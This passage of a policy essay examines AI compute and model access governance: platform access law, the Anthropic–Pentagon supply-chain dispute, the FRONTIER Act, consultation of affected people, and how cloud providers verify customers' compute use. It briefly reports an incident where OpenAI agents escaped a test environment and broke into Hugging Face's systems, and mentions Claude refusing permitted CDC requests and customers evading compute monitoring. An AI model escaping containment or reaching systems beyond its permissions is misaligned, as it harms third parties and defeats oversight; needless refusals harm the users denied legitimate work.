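EU law does more to make dominant companies open their platforms. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be abusing its position by keeping another company's car-charging app off Android Auto, a platform built for outside apps. The court allowed an exception if opening the platform would compromise its security. A dominant AI provider could try a similar defence, but it would have to justify refusing access.

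### Parler and Amazon

In January 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, because of Parler's moderation procedures. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and after the attack on the US Capitol, Parler proposed to have volunteers remove such posts. AWS concluded that Parler had no "effective process" for complying with AWS's terms and suspended its account.

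Parler sued, arguing that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a competitor that also used AWS, and that the contract gave Parler 30 days to fix a serious breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found very little evidence of a conspiracy and read the contract as allowing AWS to act immediately when a customer broke its acceptable-use rules.

This was only a preliminary ruling, and Parler soon dropped the federal case. But the ruling suggests that an American cloud company with an ordinary contract can enforce a process requirement it never spelled out. AWS had not told Parler how many moderators it needed or how fast they had to work, but it told the court that Parler had a backlog of 26,000 reports about posts. Moderation with that backlog would be hard to call effective under any definition. Parler came back online with a smaller host after about five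 weeks, so AWS had much less power over it than a company with scarce AI chips has over a large developer.

### Reasons and appeals

If OpenAI turns down Rowan, the water company, Rowan may never find out why. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process restricts governments, so Rowan has only the rights that its contract or a statute gives it.

Providers have a fair reason to withhold some explanations, since an explanation can teach a liar what to say next time. American lenders must give a refused applicant specific reasons, at least on request, but a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported a transaction as suspicious. AI providers could likewise explain ordinary refusals but withhold reasons from suspected attackers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud companies, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over content, but this doesn't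 cover applicants they never accepted.

A secret government decision is worse for the customer than a private one in one respect, because changing suppliers may not help. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She says a governance process differs from mere discretion in having published thresholds, time limits, legible outcomes and accountability. The arrangements of summer 2026 did badly on all four.

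She wants the threshold to let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. She doesn't think a compute figure is enough, because developers can stay below it and can greatly improve a model after the main training. She wants the time limit to leave the developer free to release the model when the period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. An order that sets a period of "up to 30 days" without specifying what happens on day 31 doesn't guarantee that freedom.

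De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as approval with conditions, and officials to give their reasons in writing. A developer that disagrees could appeal to a different government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. By her count, about 100 organisations had early access in August under unpublished criteria. She calls this industrial policy without accountability, because small companies and researchers have no standing to negotiate.

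The security case for secrecy is that disclosure could help attackers. The Los Angeles Times reported that David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had in effect told Washington he had built "a cyber weapon". Attackers could learn from a public test which kinds of break-in the best models can manage, and developers might train their models to pass it. Thieves would also learn from a public list of partners whose accounts to steal.

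These are good reasons to keep the test questions and perhaps the partners' names secret, but they don't justify hiding the criteria. De Mooy points out that officials have for decades published the encryption strength or chip performance that triggers export controls, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept decisions this important on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners.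 Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on developers for money, but they would be less independent of the government, because they work under Defense Department contracts and the National Security Agency is part of that department.

The need for evidence was clearest when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He may be right, but outsiders who haven't seen the government's evidence can't tell whether officials knew something he didn't. An independent reviewer with clearance could have settled the question without publishing anything dangerous.

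OpenAI objects to making government approval of customers the long-term default. Its objection would be more persuasive if it gave the customers it rejects better reasons and a proper appeal.

### Privacy and compelled monitoring

Larch may not mind telling its cloud company how many chips it needs, but its training data could contain trade secrets or patients' records. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that US law treats these two kinds of information very differently when the government demands them.

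The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not searches that a company makes on its own initiative. If a law forces the company to search, however, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child abuse, which internet companies must report when they find them. Several appeals courts have held that these companies aren't government agents, because they chose to search. Lu found no public sign that the main cloud companies inspect the models their customers train. If a new law required one of them to start, that company would struggle to argue that it was searching by choice.

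A customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and sell a service that hides data from the cloud company even during processing. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which creates that expectation. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which doesn't, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. The law on billing records is clearer. Since *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), Americans have had no Fourth Amendment protection for the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat the number of chips and hours a customer buys the same way.

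The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. Lu thinks a law could require a cloud company to report that Larch used 4,000 chips for 90 days. A law that made the company judge whether Larch's model could help criminals would be harder to defend, since that judgment is partly an opinion. Lu argues that forcing the company to write software to get around its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. In 2016, the FBI similarly tried to make Apple help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the question.

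Lu therefore recommends limiting compulsory reports to objective usage records, perhaps with technology that proves compliance without revealing the data. She admits that regulators would then learn less about how dangerous a model is. A large training run might produce a harmless model, and someone might train a dangerous one with far less compute.

Requiring Larch to file its own safety documents avoids most of the search problem, because nobody has to open its data, but it still compels Larch to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Developers could bring a similar challenge to a law that made them give opinions about their models' risks. If a cloud company demanded the same documents without government pressure, neither the First nor the Fourth Amendment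 would apply. The Constitution therefore protects Larch from intrusive government monitoring but does little to limit a provider's private discretion.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Unlike most customers, the US Defense Department could retaliate against a provider whose conditions it disliked. It had used a government version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data.

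On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also warned that he might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

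Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

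The department held that elected leaders decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence for that was weak, because once the department had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't see how it was used, alter it or switch it off. The two bans were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no way to check whether the department kept them.

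The worry about refusals is better founded, because Anthropic also trains its models to decline some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department tested each new model before using it, so it could find such refusals beforehand.

The department had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under one of the laws. She agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could add sweeping penalties to punish a critic.

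On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant because the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

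The appeals ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover potentially every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. No decision was known by early December.

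If the majority's reading stands, a provider that openly states its conditions gives the department grounds to exclude it, and a provider can avoid that risk by setting none. Companies that want defence work therefore have a strong reason to set fewer conditions.

### Conditions set by law

Congress could have settled much of this dispute by deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. A ban would bind every supplier, so no company would lose business by insisting on that limit. If Congress allowed the practice, the department could at least cite a decision by elected legislators.

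The main bill on frontier AI deals with developers' safety practices instead. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have an independent audit each year of whether they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation. That organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risk, as Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains. Its review addresses the problem of a company that follows a weak framework perfectly.

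Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers could seek administrative review, though judges would have only limited power over provisional orders. This comes closer to De Mooy's tests than the secret framework does. But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

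According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped would come in November. Its main duties fall on developers, so it wouldn't obviously help a customer like Rowan. To do that, Congress would have to require providers to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals.

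Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), which implies that established companies want rules they can afford and newcomers can't.

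Amuse on X argues more specifically that if only a few organisations qualify as assessors and each appointment takes months, the shortage could keep a new developer out as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by requiring licensed assessors only for the very largest developers. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the assessor market every year. In September, Trump made nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's, saying that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

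The risk of regulatory capture seems greater under the secret framework, where established developers help choose the trusted partners and outsiders can't see the criteria. A small company can at least read a statute, challenge it in court and lobby to change it.

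## The case for requiring consultation with affected people

The patients, tenants or job applicants who will be affected by a company's product usually don't know that the company asked for access to AI compute or models. Some researchers want to require developers to consult these people before getting access. The case for this is fairly strong where the affected people are few enough to find and where someone who can refuse access hears what they said. Otherwise, evidence from other fields suggests that a consultation requirement mostly produces meetings that have little effect on decisions.

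### Local knowledge and a claim to be heard

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would keep the caesium out of the animals. The local farmers knew less about caesium than the scientists did but much more about sheep. According to Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), they warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiments for much the same reason.

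Medicine offers some statistical support for this argument. *Impact of Patient and Public Involvement on Enrolment and Retention in Clinical Trials* (Crocker et al., 2018) pooled earlier studies and found that involving patients or the public raised the odds of a person enrolling in a trial by about 16%. The gain seemed larger when the people involved had the condition being studied, though that result was exploratory. In AI, reviewers of Stanford's grant statements often flagged communities that the researchers had left out.

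The other argument is fairness. A company that imposes a risk on people arguably owes them a hearing, even if they have nothing new to tell it. Similarly, a council that wants to build a road through a neighborhood should hear the residents, even if it can guess what they will say.

These arguments call for consultations of different sizes. A dozen well-chosen people may be enough to supply the missing knowledge, but many more would have to be consulted if everyone at risk has a claim to be heard.

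### From informing to a veto

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government, ranked eight degrees of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. One of her main examples was Model Cities, a federal programme that gave cities money for poor neighbourhoods on condition that residents took part. She thought that in most of the cities, residents could advise but officials still made the decisions.

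Suppose Willow, a fictional company, wants to use a frontier model to answer a city's housing repair line and decide which tenants get a plumber first.

| Degree | What Willow must do | What the model provider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tell tenants what the system will do | The notice, and a list of who received it |
| Consulting | Ask tenants for their views and consider them | An independent record of the meeting, and Willow's reply |
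| Deciding jointly | Give tenants' representatives votes on the design | The voting rules and the signed decision |
| Veto | Get the tenants' agreement before launch | A signed agreement from someone who can speak for them |

A provider could write any of these into its contract, but only the first two would work for most customers, because joint decisions and vetoes need a group with someone authorised to speak for it. Under German law, for example, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor them. An arbitration board decides if the two can't agree. A provider could ask a German employer for a copy of that agreement with very little effort from either of them. But if the tenants have no association, Willow has nobody who can sign an agreement on their behalf.

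### The NHS design for medical scans

The most detailed design for making consultation a condition of access applies to data. The NHS AI Lab, a programme to speed up the safe use of AI in England's health service, planned a National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP) to collect scans from across the country. It asked the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, to design an assessment that applicants would have to complete before using the scans. The institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) guides applicants through the process.

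Suppose Hazel, another invented company, wants chest X-rays to train software that spots pneumonia. Its team first meets for two or three hours to fill in a template. They describe the best and worst outcomes they can imagine, both when the software works as intended and when it fails. They list who could be harmed, rate each harm by its importance, urgency, difficulty and detectability, and explain how they would reduce it. Including the write-up, this takes three to five hours. A data access committee uses the completed templates to screen applications.

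If Hazel gets through, the Lab organises a three-hour workshop on its project alone. Eight to twelve patients and members of the public attend after a two-hour induction, and are paid for their time. Hazel has 20 minutes to explain its software in plain English and another 20 to answer questions. The panel then spends 45 to 60 minutes discussing who might benefit or be harmed, with help from a "critical friend", an impartial specialist in technology and society. Hazel's developers listen, and speak only if the facilitator asks them about a technical or factual point. A panellist who uses a wheelchair might mention that hospitals always X-ray her sitting down, and ask whether Hazel's software was trained on images like hers.

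Hazel then revises its template. Meanwhile, a rapporteur appointed by the NHS writes a separate report, using notes that the panellists have checked, and sends it to the committee. If Hazel left out the question about wheelchairs, the committee would find it in the rapporteur's report. This separate report is probably the best feature of the design, because a company that keeps the only record of its own consultation can leave out the awkward parts.

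The committee judges the quality of the assessment along with the rest of the application and decides whether Hazel gets the scans. The panel has no vote and Hazel doesn't have to adopt its suggestions, so its role is consultative. But the committee can refuse access after reading the panel's views, which gives Hazel a reason to take the panel seriously.

If Hazel succeeds, it has two weeks to add any replies to the committee's concerns before the NHS publishes the assessment. Hazel revisits the assessment after two years, or earlier if the product changes significantly. Unsuccessful applicants don't have to publish their assessments, though the committee may release anonymised observations about them. This probably makes applicants more candid, but it also means outsiders can't easily tell whether a panel's objections ever led to a rejection.

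### What happened to it

The UK government announced a pilot in February 2022. Its *UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI* described the assessment as "a condition of accessing NHS data". According to slides by Ipsos (2022) for a public dialogue on health data, the trial started that spring.

What happened next is hard to trace. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, still describes the assessment as "being trialled", although a banner above it describes the programme as completed. The page gives no results.

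The platform may never have opened. Karpathakis, Pencheon and Cushnan (2024) still called it a proposal in *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*. Two of them had worked at the NHS's digital agency, and the third was its director of AI. The list of programmes in NHS England's *AI in imaging* also omits the platform.

The trial was also meant to cover an existing collection of scans from COVID-19 patients. NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID)* says that a committee of the Lab manages access. NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) privacy notice*, edited in June 2026, describes a "formal and stringent application process". Neither mentions the assessment or a patient workshop.

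By then, the health department had cut the Lab's budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). The cut may have hurt the trial, but that is a guess. The design is still a useful one for a provider to copy, though there is no known evidence that a panel changed a project.

### Participation-washing and other objections

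Willow could invite tenants to a meeting and then launch its system unchanged. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of consultation "participation-washing". The tenants might be worse off than if nobody had asked them, because Willow could then tell the city that they had helped to design the system.

This is the sceptics' worry about paperwork, applied to consultation. It seems to me a stronger objection to weak requirements than to consultation itself.

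Sloane and colleagues still want participation, but they want it to last longer and fit its context. They also suggest a shared database of failures so that companies can learn from each other's mistakes.

They also point out that people already do a lot of unpaid work for AI developers, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Consultation could add to this, especially for patient groups and charities that get the same request from every company in their field. One answer is to pay people, as the NHS design does. If each of twelve panellists spent nine hours on Hazel's project, including the induction and a review of its revisions, paying them an assumed £25 an hour would cost £2,700, which is very little next to the cost of a large training run. Finding enough people is harder, because a provider with 200 customers would need 200 workshops, with 1,600 to 2,400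 seats to fill.

A panel of twelve people can't represent a country. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that its panel may not be statistically representative, and aims instead for a range of ages, regions, backgrounds and health conditions among those likely to be affected. Such a panel is a reasonable way to find problems the developers missed but a poor way to get consent, because its members can't agree to a risk on behalf of other patients.

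General-purpose models could affect almost anyone, which makes it harder to consult the people affected. A developer can still consult a sample of the public about general rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the results, and it showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on the company's own principles, while doing about as well at language and maths. But the participants were all American, and people voting on general principles are unlikely to think of specific uses such as a housing repair line.

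It therefore makes more sense to require the company that builds a particular product to do the consulting. Willow knows who its tenants are, while the developer of the underlying model doesn't. This approach doesn't cover dangers such as an engineered toxin, which could harm anyone and which most people have no special knowledge of. Biosecurity specialists and elected legislators seem better placed to deal with those.

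### What consultation requirements have changed elsewhere

Banks that adopt the Equator Principles, a set of standards launched in 2003, already promise to finance large projects such as dams and pipelines only if the borrower assesses the harm and, for the riskier projects, consults the affected communities. But the reports that the banks must publish mostly count projects by risk category, industry and region. They can show that a bank applied its procedure, but not whether consultation changed any project.

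Several banks that had adopted the principles helped to finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which crosses the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe objected that nobody had consulted it properly, and thousands of people protested in 2016. Some banks sold their share of the loan, but oil began to flow in 2017. The dispute later led the banks to tighten the principles' rules on Indigenous peoples in rich countries, which had relied largely on local law.

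Better evidence comes from development programmes that give villages money on condition that residents help decide how to spend it. Researchers have assigned villages to these programmes at random, which lets them separate the effect of the requirement from everything else.

In Sierra Leone, a programme supported by the World Bank required villages to involve women and young people. For instance, one of the three signatories on each village's bank account had to be a woman. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) compared 118 villages in the programme with 118 outside it. The programme villages followed the rules and ended up with better local facilities. The researchers then offered every village a choice between salt and batteries to see how it decided. Women and young people played no greater part in the decision in programme villages than in the others, even though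 the programme had required their involvement for years. The requirement worked while the money depended on it, but it didn't change how villages made other decisions.

The form of participation matters too. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (2017), by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 250 Afghan villages to choose projects through consultation meetings or secret ballots. Local elites had more influence over the choice in villages that held meetings. Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports a similar experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Villagers were much more satisfied when they voted directly than when representatives met to choose, although the choice of projects changed much less. If a provider asked Willow's tenants whether they were happy with the consultation, they could easily say yes even if the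 meeting had changed nothing.

A company whose critics want it to drop a profitable feature has more at stake than a village choosing between a road and a well, so it would probably resist more.

Medical research offers a closer and more encouraging comparison. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder, requires researchers to involve patients and others with a stake in the results. Forsythe and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Engagement in Research*, reviewed 126 articles about projects it funded and found many reports of patients changing the projects by helping to choose what a study measured, adapt treatments or recruit participants. However, these reports came from the projects' own researchers, and the review did not compare the projects with others that lacked the requirement.

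### What a provider would have to specify

The published requirements of OpenAI's Daybreak programme and the American rule on rented chips don't include consulting the people a product will affect. Microsoft's custom voice service comes closer, because it requires customers to get permission from the person whose voice they copy and to upload a recording of that person agreeing. This gives that person a veto, which works because there is one affected person and the customer knows who it is.

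A condition for Willow would need more detail, because a vague requirement is easy to avoid. EU data protection law, for example, requires organisations that assess a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which gives organisations wide discretion not to consult them.

The provider would first have to decide who takes part. It might ask for twelve tenants who had requested a repair in the past year, including some who speak little English, and have someone other than Willow recruit them. They would need to meet before Willow signed a contract with a launch date, while it could still change the system. A week before the meeting, each tenant would get a short, plain-language description of how the system ranks calls, how often it made mistakes in tests, and what happens to a caller it misunderstands.

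Suppose a tenant says that people with damp in a child's bedroom often report it as "a smell", and that the system puts smells at the bottom of the list. The condition has to specify what Willow must do in response. The weakest version would let Willow note the comment and change nothing. A stronger one would make Willow either change the ranking or explain in writing why it won't, and send its answer to the provider with an independent record of the meeting.

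The provider could also refuse access if it found the explanation inadequate. That would give the tenants more influence, but the provider would have to make another judgement in private, about housing repairs, which it probably knows little about. Requiring an answer to every serious objection is easier to apply fairly. If Willow also had to give the tenants its answer, they could take it to the city, which can still refuse to buy the system.

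## Whether a provider can check what it is told

Suppose Larch, the detergent company, tells a cloud company that it is an independent business in Rotterdam, that it will use 4,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train a model of how proteins behave, and that the finished model won't help anyone design a toxin. The cloud company can check the amount of compute quite well from its own records. It can check Larch's identity with some effort, and it can tell roughly what type of work the chips are doing. It can't check the claim about toxins without testing the model or finding someone who can, and even good tests leave some doubt.

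### Who the customer is

Cloud companies already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this, and that websites already offer to make convincing identity documents with AI. But few customers rent thousands of chips, so a provider can investigate each of these closely. Banks do this with risky clients, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns them.

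Such a check would probably expose a company that exists only on paper. It would work less well against a real local business that rents chips for someone else, an arrangement some Chinese developers have reportedly considered. Login locations and time zones might give the provider a hint, but the provider would mostly have to trust the business not to pass on its access.

### How much compute it uses

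A cloud company has to know how many chips each customer has, and for how long, or it couldn't send a bill. Heim and colleagues think customers would find these records very hard or impossible to falsify. The provider can use them to estimate training compute, with the same sum that put Larch's run just over 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the customer achieves, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Take the 758 H100s that would just exceed the American limit on renting to restricted companies. At 40% utilisation, working on 16-bit numbers, they would take over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations:

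758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33.3 million seconds, or 386 days

The provider knows every figure in this calculation except the utilisation. At 30% the run would take 514 days, and at 100%, which is impossible in practice, it would take 154. No customer could therefore reach the threshold in less than 154 days on these chips with 16-bit numbers, whatever it told the provider. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the minimum falls to 77 days. Billing records therefore give an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model, but the true figure may be much lower, since the customer may have left chips idle or divided them among several jobs.

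A provider can narrow the estimate without reading the customer's data. It can use counters on the chips that record how much work they do, or measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that providers often collect data like these already, to keep their machines running well. Some customers rent whole machines without any of the provider's software on them. The provider can't use the counters on those machines, but it can still measure power and traffic.

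The estimate becomes much weaker if the customer uses two providers. Suppose Larch trains a model for 45 days with one cloud company, then copies the half-trained model to another and trains it for 45 more days. Each company correctly counts about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but the model's training has used twice that many.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also watch the rate of use. Larch's 4,000 chips would cross the threshold in 86 days, so either company would have reason to ask Larch about its plans. Larch could halve the rate at each company by renting 2,000 chips from both at the same time. The two halves would then have to keep exchanging data, which would probably slow the training and would show up in the traffic each company meters. Each company could suspect that outside machines were taking part, but it couldn't tell how many without the other's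 records.

### What the work is for

Training a large model leaves a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips stay busy at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging data with each other in regular ways and sending little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that used measurements of this kind of activity to tell apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, after training on over 3,000 jobs. However, researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of machine, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify. Even with a 5% error rate, a provider with 200 customers would mislabel about ten of them, and might report some of those to a regulator by mistake.

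A customer can also disguise its work, for example by using inefficient methods, but this costs money. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, Larch's chips would cost about $17.3 million, so a disguise that lengthened the training by a fifth would add about $3.5 million.

The pattern can show that Larch is training a large model, but not that the model is for detergent. Training a model to design toxins could use the same chips in the same way. To tell the difference, the cloud company would need to see Larch's code or data. A model provider can check more because it receives the customer's requests, but it can't see what the customer does with the answers.

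Microsoft ran into this problem in 2025. Its terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company said that a review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken those terms. In August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

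After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired lawyers to investigate again. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised to keep those private. The review supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get.

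Microsoft knew who its customer was and how much storage it used, but from outside, stored phone calls look much like any other data. Its records became useful once someone had told it what to look for. By then it was late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. The case mainly concerned storage, not model training, and nobody knows how many similar breaches stay hidden. But it suggests that a provider needs a way for insiders to report what its records can't show. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims, along with human audits, tamper-resistant software records and special hardware.

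### Size as a trigger for paperwork

Providers can check compute better than anything else, but using it to decide which customers must file safety documents works only if the dangerous models are also the large ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training, and many of the models used "considerably less".

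The post calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If he is right, California's threshold still covers the models that worry people most, at least until developers learn to train equally strong ones with less compute.

Anthropic wants a lower threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June the company had recommended 10²⁵ operations for large developers, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he also blamed reliance on the higher threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's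 agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives a different explanation for why nobody had to report the break-in. California requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. If that explanation is right, a lower compute threshold wouldn't have required anyone to report it.

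A lower threshold also covers more customers. A developer needs only a tenth as many chips to reach 10²⁵ operations as to reach 10²⁶ in the same time, so Larch would have to file only under the lower threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). But later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 versus 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

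Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model's abilities. These would probably track danger better than compute does. However, a cloud company can't see a model's loss or test scores in its billing records, so it would have to trust the customer to report them. Compute is the only trigger it can calculate itself, so it is a reasonable first filter, though a poor guide to which models are safe. A provider could add triggers that don't depend on size, such as training on biological data, but it would again have to rely on customers to disclose this.

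### Whether the safeguards work

Larch might report that its finished model refused all 100 requests for help with a toxin. If the model actually failed 3% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048. The result rules out failure rates much above 3%, but a model that failed 2% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing. Larch could rule out lower failure rates by testing more requests, provided they resembled what real attackers would ask.

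To repeat the test behind a claim like Larch's, the cloud company would also need the requests themselves, the rules for judging answers, the scoring method and the exact version of the model (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). Developers often withhold the requests. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

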